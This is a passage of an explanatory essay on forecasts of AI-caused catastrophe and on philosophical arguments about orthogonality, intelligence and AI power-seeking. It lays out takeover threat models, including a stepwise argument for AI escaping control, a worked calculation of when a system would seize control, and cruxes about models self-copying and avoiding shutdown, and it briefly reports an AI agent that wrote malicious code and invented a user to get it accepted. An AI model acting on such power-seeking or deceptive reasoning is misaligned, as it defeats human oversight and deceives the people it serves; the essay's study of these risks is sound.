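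One explanation is that the participants argued badly. Karger recalled exchanges in which a specialist cited the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster answered that this was only one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion stalled there. In a comment on the institute's announcement, one former participant remembered waiting more than a week for feedback from a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated subjects. A reader there also noted that 51% of specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so many superforecasters probably had little chance to hear the case for concern from someone who knew it well.

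The organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, suggested a less flattering explanation in a later paper, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025). They note that the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed faint clues as ideal reasoners would. It is less puzzling, they suggest, if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when they won't be embarrassed in their lifetimes by a wrong forecast. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

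The overestimate does look like a bias. The pattern of short-term and long-term forecasts is weaker evidence of one, because a person with a sound argument for concern would produce it too. Anyone who accepts the standard argument expects little harm until AI systems can outmatch people and a great deal afterwards, so they would have made unremarkable predictions for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100 without any wishful reading of the evidence. The explanation also applies to both groups, since superforecasters faced no more risk of embarrassment in 2100 than specialists did.

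### The search for cruxes

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller study to find out whether better conversation would help. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must first restate each other's views fairly and then look together for evidence that would change their minds. The team chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given extinction from AI a probability below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended or approved many of them.

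The participants worked for eight weeks, the median sceptic for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They debated online and in about 35 moderated video calls, each between one sceptic and one concerned participant. When asked at the end for the best arguments on both sides, each group described its opponents' case in terms that closely matched the opponents' own. Misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to explain why the forecasts did not converge.

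The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six credited how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, and none of the six gave an explanation that amounted to conceding the argument to the sceptics. The two groups' ranges almost met, with the most worried sceptic finishing at 2% and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%.

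These percentages cover fewer outcomes than "existential catastrophe" usually does. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that kept people alive and prosperous would not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast because they had come to think a takeover was somewhat more likely and a collapse somewhat less likely. The concerned group's 20% forecast therefore probably understates how much they feared losing control of AI.

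The main task was to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas. Every two weeks the team turned about 11 of the best into precise questions, on which everyone spent roughly ten minutes each, and the most promising of these received about an hour. For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The team then worked out what each person must think if it did not happen, using the rule that today's probability is the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

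P(catastrophe) = P(crux) × P(catastrophe if crux) + P(no crux) × P(catastrophe if no crux)

Suppose a worried person gives catastrophe a 25% chance and some reassuring event a 20% chance. If seeing the event would lower their estimate of catastrophe to 6.2%, not seeing it must raise the estimate to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. Rosenberg and colleagues use this as an example of a fairly good crux. By their measure, it would be between 5% and 10% as informative as an oracle's answer on whether the catastrophe would occur.

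One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Progress in many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI, both popular subjects in public debate, were weak cruxes.

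The most informative questions for the concerned participants were mostly about alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and actual demonstrations of AI seeking power. Both groups also found it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds. This could be sensible, since trusted colleagues usually have reasons for changing their minds, but it could also keep a whole group from correcting a shared mistake.

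The measure behind the 5% reduction weights each event by how likely each person thinks it is, so the small figure does not mean that evidence hardly matters to these people. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave the METR result a probability of about 1%, and would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. That tenfold increase is large, but it barely affects the average because they thought the result so unlikely. Someone at 0.1% also cannot consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of ending up above 1%. The study shows that neither side expected to be persuaded by 2030, but not how far they would move if the other side's predictions came true.

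### Agreement about the next thousand years

The gap was much smaller when the team asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the human population, or push people's average well-being below 4 out of 10. Both groups also thought AI would probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics.

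They disagreed about what would follow, and how soon. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need great physical abilities to do severe harm, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people. They also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, but this explains only part of the difference. The sceptics' median probability for an event that killed more than 60% of humanity before 2100 was still 1%, compared with 32% for the concerned participants.

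Many of the sceptics were therefore uneasy about AI but expected the danger later. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The agreement deserves some caution, because the team changed the period and the outcome at the same time, and nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead. But it counts against the idea that these sceptics found the question confused, because they gave the feared outcomes substantial probabilities.

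Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future. A reader commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study suggested that this last difference comes from the positions themselves, because people who expect the future to resemble the past can cite the record, while people who predict a break with it have to offer a theory. If so, the concerned participants' reliance on theory is weak evidence of how they reason on other subjects.

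### Newer forecasts

Since 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, people in the industry, economists and policy researchers, together with superforecasters and members of the public. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, under different assumptions about progress up to 2030. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports, the median expert gave these probabilities:

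| If progress by 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the slow-progress scenario, where AI remains a capable assistant. That share rose to about two thirds in the rapid-progress scenario, where AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

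The tournament used the same death toll and final date as LEAP, so we can compare their figures. LEAP's experts gave 2% for the slow scenario, about the same as the superforecasters of 2022, and 10% for the rapid one, close to the AI specialists' 12%. Different assumptions about speed may explain some of the 2022 disagreement, but probably not all of it, because most capability milestones made poor cruxes in the adversarial collaboration. Still, LEAP's experts think speed matters, and optimists and pessimists among them agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

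Neither 2% nor 10% is the panel's overall estimate, and averaging them would not produce one. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that even the slow scenario in LEAP's first wave assumed substantial progress, including AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Respondents who expected stagnation could only choose it as the nearest match. Connacher Murphy, one of LEAP's authors, replied that respondents were asked for the best match and were sophisticated enough to understand this.

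Bouchard also found that the institute had misreported a forecast. It said the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but it had asked experts what share of panellists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030. An expert's estimate of that share is different from the probability they give to rapid progress, so the 23% can't be used to weight the two catastrophe figures when combining them. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

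Superforecasters' predictions of AI progress have caught up with those of experts. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, meaning AI that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date, if it happens at all, of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Since the summer of 2025, superforecasters had also raised their view of AI's likely effect on society by about twice as much as experts had. In the ninth wave, superforecasters gave a median 70% chance, and experts 62%, that an AI-driven accident or attack would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

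The institute's Wave 9 summary gives the catastrophe figures for experts only, so it does not show whether superforecasters have also moved closer to experts on that question. If the two groups now agree about progress but their estimates of catastrophe still differ several-fold, then different views about progress were never the main source of their disagreement.

People who lead AI safety work give much higher probabilities. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk, surveyed attendees. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5%, the typical researcher's answer in Grace's survey, to 95%.

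The selection effect is severe, as the organisers acknowledge. People who think a danger is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it, and even fewer are invited to a meeting about it. Expecting AGI soon is another reason to enter the field. The respondents' median date was 2033, 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts' figure, even though the summit's definition also required AI to do most manual jobs. One critic estimated that the circle the guests came from represents only about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

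The wording also makes comparison harder. Some respondents did not regard permanent disempowerment as necessarily bad, and one put extinction below 10%. Not all of them had misaligned AI in mind. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted the field to spend more on preventing people from using AI to seize power, while respondents on average leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI. The survey is useful for learning what leaders in the field believe, but it adds little to the evidence that they are right.

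### The record so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate overall, and that both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two crude rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The participants' median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's.

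Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school students. Specialists had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this question and three others on AI benchmarks, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

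This favours the specialists only modestly, because the four questions all depend on how quickly language models improved and are therefore closer to one test than to four. Climate specialists did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, but the specialists did so by more. Specialists in both fields predicted faster change than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate only on AI, where progress was fast.

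One of the LEAP experts' forecasts about mathematics can now also be tested. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was 60% by 2040. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

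The panel had given such a result a 60% chance by the end of 2040, but the proof came early. If the experts assumed a constant chance each year, their forecast would imply only about a 7% chance by November 2026. One early success is weak evidence against a forecast, but it is consistent with the benchmark results, which had already shown that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI.

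The implications for catastrophe are much less clear. Faster progress supports the first step of the standard argument, that people can build superintelligence, and leaves less time for the other steps. It does not show that such systems will have harmful goals or that people will fail to control them. The participants in the adversarial collaboration agreed almost exactly on how likely powerful AI is by 2100, but their probabilities of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. LEAP's experts gave an estimate five times as high for rapid progress as for slow progress. If the sceptics raised their estimate by the same factor, it would go from 0.12% to 0.6%, still far below 20%.

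The institute also compared each tournament participant's accuracy on the questions resolved so far with their long-run risk estimates, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not reliably more or less worried than the others.

Waiting will do less to resolve the disagreement than one might expect. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on this subject is slow and that there are few good short-term proxies for the outcomes that matter. Even survival until 2100 would be only weak evidence for the sceptics. The median sceptic thought survival 99.88% likely and the median concerned participant 80%, so it would favour the sceptic by odds of only about five to four.

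### Percentages and "1 in X"

Another weakness of the low forecasts is that small probabilities depend heavily on how the researcher asks for them. Critics of these surveys often cite the 750,000-fold difference that Karger's team found in 2023, and Bouchard used it to argue that the wording of a question can badly distort the answers. The figure is correct, but it comes from a particular group of people, and more than the wording changed.

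Karger's team also surveyed the public alongside the tournament, recruiting 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the specialists' figures. The team then showed the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller than 5%, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

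This experiment included no superforecasters or AI specialists, and Karger said in 2024 that his team had not yet tried it on them. An employee of the institute, commenting under its announcement, expected a weaker effect in both groups, because specialists mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could be large. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' answers only a hundredfold, their 0.38% estimate would fall to about 1 in 26,000.

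The team also changed both the answer format and the list of examples, so it is impossible to tell from the result which change mattered. When they later removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. These respondents probably meant "as unlikely as anything you can name" rather than a particular figure. High answers can be confusing too. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist about AI before putting the chance of extinction at around 15%.

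The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were practised forecasters, but their forecasts were also unstable. The 11 sceptics broadly agreed, yet their first forecasts ranged from one in a billion to 3%, a thirty-million-fold difference. By the end, the group's lowest forecast had risen a thousandfold to one in a million, which is still practically zero on a percentage scale. It would be unwise to conclude much from the difference between 0.1% and 0.001%. The difference between the sceptics and the people who said 20% is more meaningful, because 20% is well within the range of probabilities that people use every day.

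Researchers can test which format works better by asking about rare events whose frequency is known. Karger tried this on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who guessed that fewer than one American in a million dies of a bee or wasp sting. He told her that lightning kills about one in 300,000, and she changed her answer to one in 70,000. The example brought her closer to the true figure, which he said is about one in 50,000. His team has begun a larger experiment to learn whether examples usually help.

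## Does the argument use the word "intelligence" in two senses?

A forecaster who gives AI catastrophe a probability of 20%, or of 0.1%, usually takes for granted that the steps of the standard argument fit together. Two philosophers deny that they do. One of them is the Vincent Müller who surveyed AI experts with Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the argument its best-known form. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

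- **Singularity claim:** AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
- **Orthogonality thesis:** An agent of any intelligence, high or low, could have any goal.
- **Conclusion:** Humanity therefore faces an existential risk from such AI.

Unusually for critics, Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, provided "intelligence" means something different in each. In the singularity claim, it means what they call general intelligence. People imagine a mind like ours but better, which would surpass us at almost everything we do, including thinking about which goals are worth having.

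When Bostrom explains the orthogonality thesis, however, he means something narrower, the skill of finding means to a given end. This is instrumental intelligence, and decision theory has a formula for it:

expected utility of an action = sum over all possible outcomes of P(outcome if the agent takes the action) × utility of the outcome

An outcome's utility is a number that represents how much the agent wants it. A more skilful agent estimates probabilities better and considers more actions, but it takes the utilities as given. With different utilities, it would use the same skill to pursue a different goal. In this sense of "intelligence", the orthogonality thesis is close to true by definition.

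An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through is invalid, even if every premise is true. For example, banks lend money and the Thames has two banks, but it does not follow that the Thames has two lenders. Saying that general intelligence includes the instrumental kind would not fix the argument for existential risk, because the thesis would then hold for only one part of the machine's mind, and the rest might reflect on a harmful goal and drop it.

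### Two attempts at repair

The obvious repair is to use one meaning throughout, and Müller and Cannon try both.

If "intelligence" means general intelligence, they find the orthogonality thesis doubtful. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether this was a good way to spend a life, and stop. People sometimes examine their goals, revise them and act on the new ones, so a machine that surpassed people at everything should be able to do the same. They claim only that intelligence is connected to the ability to reflect on goals, not that clever beings are automatically good.

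If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim becomes doubtful. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beats the best human players but threatens nobody, because it processes nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account facts outside the game, such as the fact that it cannot win once somebody turns it off. A foot soldier finds good ways to carry out orders, while a general keeps asking what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A machine that could reconsider the problem as a general does would, they argue, already have the richer intelligence that the instrumental reading was meant to avoid.

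Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with a vastly improved AlphaGo. For the argument to work, this machine must be able to conclude that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or kill everyone to improve its chances. Yet it must apparently be unable to conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no good reason why it could reach the first kind of conclusion but not the second.

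They also consider two assumptions that might save the argument. One is relativism, on which no goal is better than any other, so a machine could not discover a better one by reflecting. They say that nobody who warns of AI risk has openly stated and defended this assumption. The other is that a machine might see what is right but have no motive to do it. They grant that this is possible but say it needs its own defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. They conclude that the argument may still be sound, or that there may be a better one, and that the stakes make the risk worth investigating.

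The computer scientist Yorick Wilks raised a related doubt two years earlier in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019). A superintelligence could override anything its programmers had fixed, so a permanent goal would have to be its own choice, and Wilks asked why it would limit itself like that.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

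He uses Bostrom's example of a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose something leads it to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for "better" is its current goal, so it compares how many paperclips there will be if it keeps that goal with how many there will be if it switches. Switching nearly always means fewer, so it keeps the goal. This also answers Wilks, since a machine that is free to rewrite its goals has a reason not to.

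A machine may sometimes have reason to change its final goal. For example, a stronger machine might threaten to smash the paperclip maker and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offer to maintain 10^17 paperclips if the paperclip maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The paperclip maker would accept because that would leave more paperclips. So Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, whether often or seldom, but he thinks it would rarely change them.

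His answer to the Go example depends on the difference between considering a statement and accepting it. A superintelligence could consider any thought a person can. But to a machine that cares only about Go, "killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal" means that killing everyone would lose it some games, which is false. If "negative utility" instead means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the machine can accept the statement without changing its plans, because it does not care about suffering.

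This seems a good answer to the charge that the line is arbitrary. The machine freely reconsiders its means and judges them all by the same end. The general in Müller and Cannon's own example does the same when she gives up a battle because she still wants to win the war. She may also ask whether the war is just, but that is a different question, and she could be a superb strategist without asking it.

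One of the two weaknesses Häggström admits is in his answer to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why the machine couldn't rise above paperclips. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal must always have been something like "make paperclips until a worthier goal turns up". He concedes that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal, which is part of what the critics question.

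The larger gap concerns moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. For moral realism to make the paperclip machine safe, any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover these truths, and any such agent who knew them would have to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, most of his reasoning fails. He doubts it but can't rule it out, so he treats it as a reason to lower the probability of catastrophe. Someone who would otherwise put the risk at 10%, but who sees a 20% chance that the Tall Order is true and makes AI safe, should lower their estimate to 8%.

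Even that reduction may be overstated, because the true morality might not favour people. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically. Bostrom considered a machine morally obliged to convert all matter, including human brains, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

The charge that the argument is invalid therefore fails, but the argument is weaker than it first looked. Broad skill at reaching goals is enough to make a machine dangerous, and it is compatible with bad goals. However, the orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. The possibility of a machine whose only goal is making paperclips does not show that the machines companies build will have harmful goals, which would take evidence about how training shapes goals.

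Häggström's mechanism also protects a goal only if the machine already has a clear one. He remarks that people often don't know what their final goals are, if they have any, and that this makes them easy to influence. An AI system that learned from human writing could be just as unclear about its goals. Reflection might then change them, though not necessarily for the better, since it has made some people pacifists and others terrorists.

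### Is intelligence one quantity?

Other critics object that intelligence is not a single quantity that engineers can raise without limit. François Chollet, who created the AI programming tool Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes and answers him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence, relying partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found the theorem trivial and its use annoying. The theorem averages over every conceivable world, including worlds where the past is no guide to the future, but our own world is full of patterns.

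Yudkowsky shows why this matters with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails:

P(next toss is heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The rule gives heads a probability of 5/6 after four heads and no tails. It can learn any bias, and if the coin turns out to be fair, it does little worse than someone who knew that from the start. But it cannot learn patterns in the order of the tosses, so if the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon predicts every toss. The person is therefore the more general predictor in a world that contains such sequences, even though neither is best in every conceivable world.

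Chollet also wrote that human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as octopus intelligence is specialised in being an octopus. Yudkowsky replied that people have walked on the Moon, where conditions are very different from those they evolved for. In a later post, which Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet adds that intelligence has an upper bound, so improving it is like making a ball rounder, with less to gain each time. He may be right, but we do not know how close people are to the bound. A takeover also would not require unlimited intelligence. Systems that reasoned no better than a good engineer might succeed by working faster and running as a million copies.

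The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that people misunderstand what intelligence consists of. She cites research suggesting that human thought depends on the body and on emotion, and says that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a separate "pure rationality". She criticises Bostrom's paperclip machine and the AI researcher Stuart Russell's example of a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by getting rid of people. She says both examples seem to rest on the assumption that a machine could be superintelligent without basic common sense.

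Her evidence shows how abilities fit together in people, but machines may be organised differently. She says only that it is "not at all clear" that these abilities can be separated. Russell's machine also doesn't need to lack common sense. It could understand that nobody wanted this result and still produce it, because its goal was a particular carbon dioxide level.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a more careful case against a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to weigh success at one against failure at another, so two equally reasonable scoring systems might give the same machine very different scores. People who say that intelligence will grow exponentially therefore need to explain what they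 are measuring. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to stay "strange", superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. They do not infer that it is safe, and they warn that people with too narrow an idea of intelligence may fail to notice a highly intelligent system.

The term AGI is also ambiguous. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Mitchell (2024) reports that AI researchers disagree about whether it means anything coherent. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech (not the Vincent Müller mentioned above), calls AGI an illusion in the subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). According to a Georgia Tech summary, he complains that some computer scientists use the term for AI that matches human intelligence and others for AI that surpasses it.

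That complaint is conceptual, but Mueller's other points are empirical. He says that people always set an AI system's direction, that they can reprogram one that misbehaves, and that AI could not escape control without robots, a power supply and infrastructure of its own. He says the boat-racing program circled for points because its reward was badly designed. Researchers who worry about existential risk agree about the cause, but they doubt that people will always notice such faults in time or still be able to correct them.

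### The argument without the word

Mitchell recalls that in 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott advised colleagues who named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" to call such a part "G0034" instead, and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. The same test can be applied to the standard argument. This version leaves out the words "intelligence", "superintelligence" and "AGI", and uses "key tasks" to mean the work by which people gain and keep power: writing and breaking into software, persuading, planning, doing science and engineering, earning money, running organisations, and getting physical work done by machines or hired people.

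1. People can build AI systems that do the key tasks better than the best human teams, at low cost and in large numbers.
2. Some of these systems will steer towards particular outcomes over long periods, changing their plans when something gets in the way.
3. Some of those outcomes will differ from what the developers intended, and greater skill at the key tasks will not by itself remove the difference.
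4. For most such outcomes, a system is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, gathers resources and prevents interference, so many of these systems will try to do so.
5. Developers will release the systems anyway, because rivals are close behind or because tests did not reveal the problem.
6. The systems will then do better than everyone who tries to stop them, and people will die out or permanently lose the power to decide their own future.

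No step requires a single scale of intelligence, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept the wording. Good's intelligence explosion, which would speed up step 1, doesn't require one either. It requires only that AI systems get better at AI research tasks and that each improvement makes the next come sooner. Yudkowsky had moved in this direction by 2017, when he said he would rather discuss "capability gain", meaning how a system's power grows with more resources and further optimisation.

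Müller and Cannon's objection still applies, but specifically to the second half of step 3. If they are right about reflection, systems that become very good at the key tasks should also tend to correct their own bad aims. This prediction about machines could turn out to be true or false.

The restatement makes the argument harder to defend, because each ability the machine needs now requires its own evidence. A writer who says "superintelligence" can give the machine any ability the story requires, because a superintelligence by definition surpasses people at nearly everything. Without that word, a system might be very good at breaking into computers but very bad at keeping a power station running, and step 6 could fail for that reason. The list of key tasks must also stay the same throughout the argument. Someone who supports step 1 with scores on mathematics problems and then assumes in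 step 6 that the system can win a conflict has repeated the original mistake of using one term in two senses.

### What the systems of 2026 change

In 2017, Chollet described the AI of the day as extremely specialised in tasks such as playing Go or sorting images. Mitchell still wrote in 2021 that playing charades was far beyond any machine. By the end of 2026, Claude had helped Levent Alpöge find his computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and in the British test that Christiano described, an agent built on Claude had written malicious code and invented a user to get it accepted. These tasks have little in common except that people also use general abilities to do them. In a *Nature* commentary reported in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues conclude that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are already generally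 intelligent.

This makes it hard to argue that the idea of broad machine ability is incoherent. It is weaker evidence against Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who wrote in February 2026 about systems that already had very broad abilities but made strange mistakes. It also doesn't show how much further such abilities can go.

Today's chatbots can also explain why people should keep promises, and can discuss every one of the thoughts that the improved AlphaGo supposedly could not have. This gives little support to Müller and Cannon's view that general ability brings moral reflection. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people approve of, so we should expect them to discuss ethics fluently whether or not their values guide their actions. Häggström's Go machine, for example, would explain why promises matter if doing so helped it win. The agent that invented a user shows that a system can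 discuss ethics well without acting on what it says, since a chatbot built on the same model would presumably have condemned the trick if asked. A single incident does not show how often this happens.

The orthogonality thesis also leaves room for a hopeful possibility. Language models learn their skills and their picture of human values from the same body of writing, so the two may usually go together in practice, though nothing guarantees it. To test this, researchers have to look at cases where acting on an ethical conclusion would make a system fail at its task, preferably when the system has no sign that anyone is checking.

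## Is it a mistake to expect capable AI to seek power?

The standard argument implies that doing right and succeeding will often conflict for a capable machine, because power helps with very different goals. This is the argument's fourth step, instrumental convergence. Ben Goertzel suspects that it sounds right mainly because people imagine machines as people, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives that suspicion a biological basis. Living things strive to survive because natural selection eliminated those that didn't, but language models have no such history. They produce text for other people's purposes and take their goals from users' prompts, so Heylighen concludes that they have no drive to preserve themselves or dominate anyone.

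That may be true of drives, but instrumental convergence doesn't require a drive. In a stock example from Stuart Russell, a machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to keep running because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. This holds whether the goal came from evolution or from a prompt. It is harder to say how far such reasons extend, since a machine could have a reason to stay on for the length of an errand without having a reason to overthrow governments.

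### From useful to catastrophic

Nick Bostrom's 2012 statement of instrumental convergence combines two claims. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates them and adds a third, which he thinks the case for existential risk requires. In plain words, they are:

- **Usefulness claim:** Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- **Pursuit claim:** Many intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
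- **Takeover claim:** Many intelligent agents will probably pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The fact that power would help an AI achieve its goals does not imply that the AI will pursue power, because getting power can require giving up other things it values. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, remarks that a billion dollars would help him with his goals, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values his time more. Pursuing power does not imply attempting a takeover either. Thorstad wants money and works for it, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

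The takeover claim requires more than the usefulness claim, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a system rates outcomes from 0 to 100 by how well they serve its goal. It expects 60 if it keeps working under human control, 95 if it seizes control, and 0 if it tries and fails. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60/95, or about 63%. That threshold rises to about 95% for a system that already expects 90 under human control, and falls to about 5% for one that expects only 5. Now suppose the system that expects 60 also dislikes overthrowing people, enough to take 50 points off a successful takeover. It would then rate a successful takeover at 45, so it wouldn't try even if success were certain. More power would help with the original goal in all of these cases, so the usefulness claim is true, but we can't predict from it alone whether the system will try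 to seize control.

The standard argument needs the takeover claim, or something close to it, to get from step 4 to the catastrophe in step 6. A system that quietly takes some extra computing time is seeking power, but it doesn't threaten anyone's future. Thorstad asks for more than necessary in one respect, though. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the version of the argument that Thorstad examines, assumes only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways. If one system were capable enough, or ran as a million copies, it might not matter that most possible agents would behave better. Defenders still have the difficult task of showing that some of the systems companies actually build would go to extremes.

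### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. The researchers wanted to know whether there is reason to expect power-seeking beyond a habit of treating machines as human. They studied an agent that moves between the states of a small, fully specified world and collects a reward in each, with the amounts set by a reward function. For a given world, they asked which actions are best under most reward functions.

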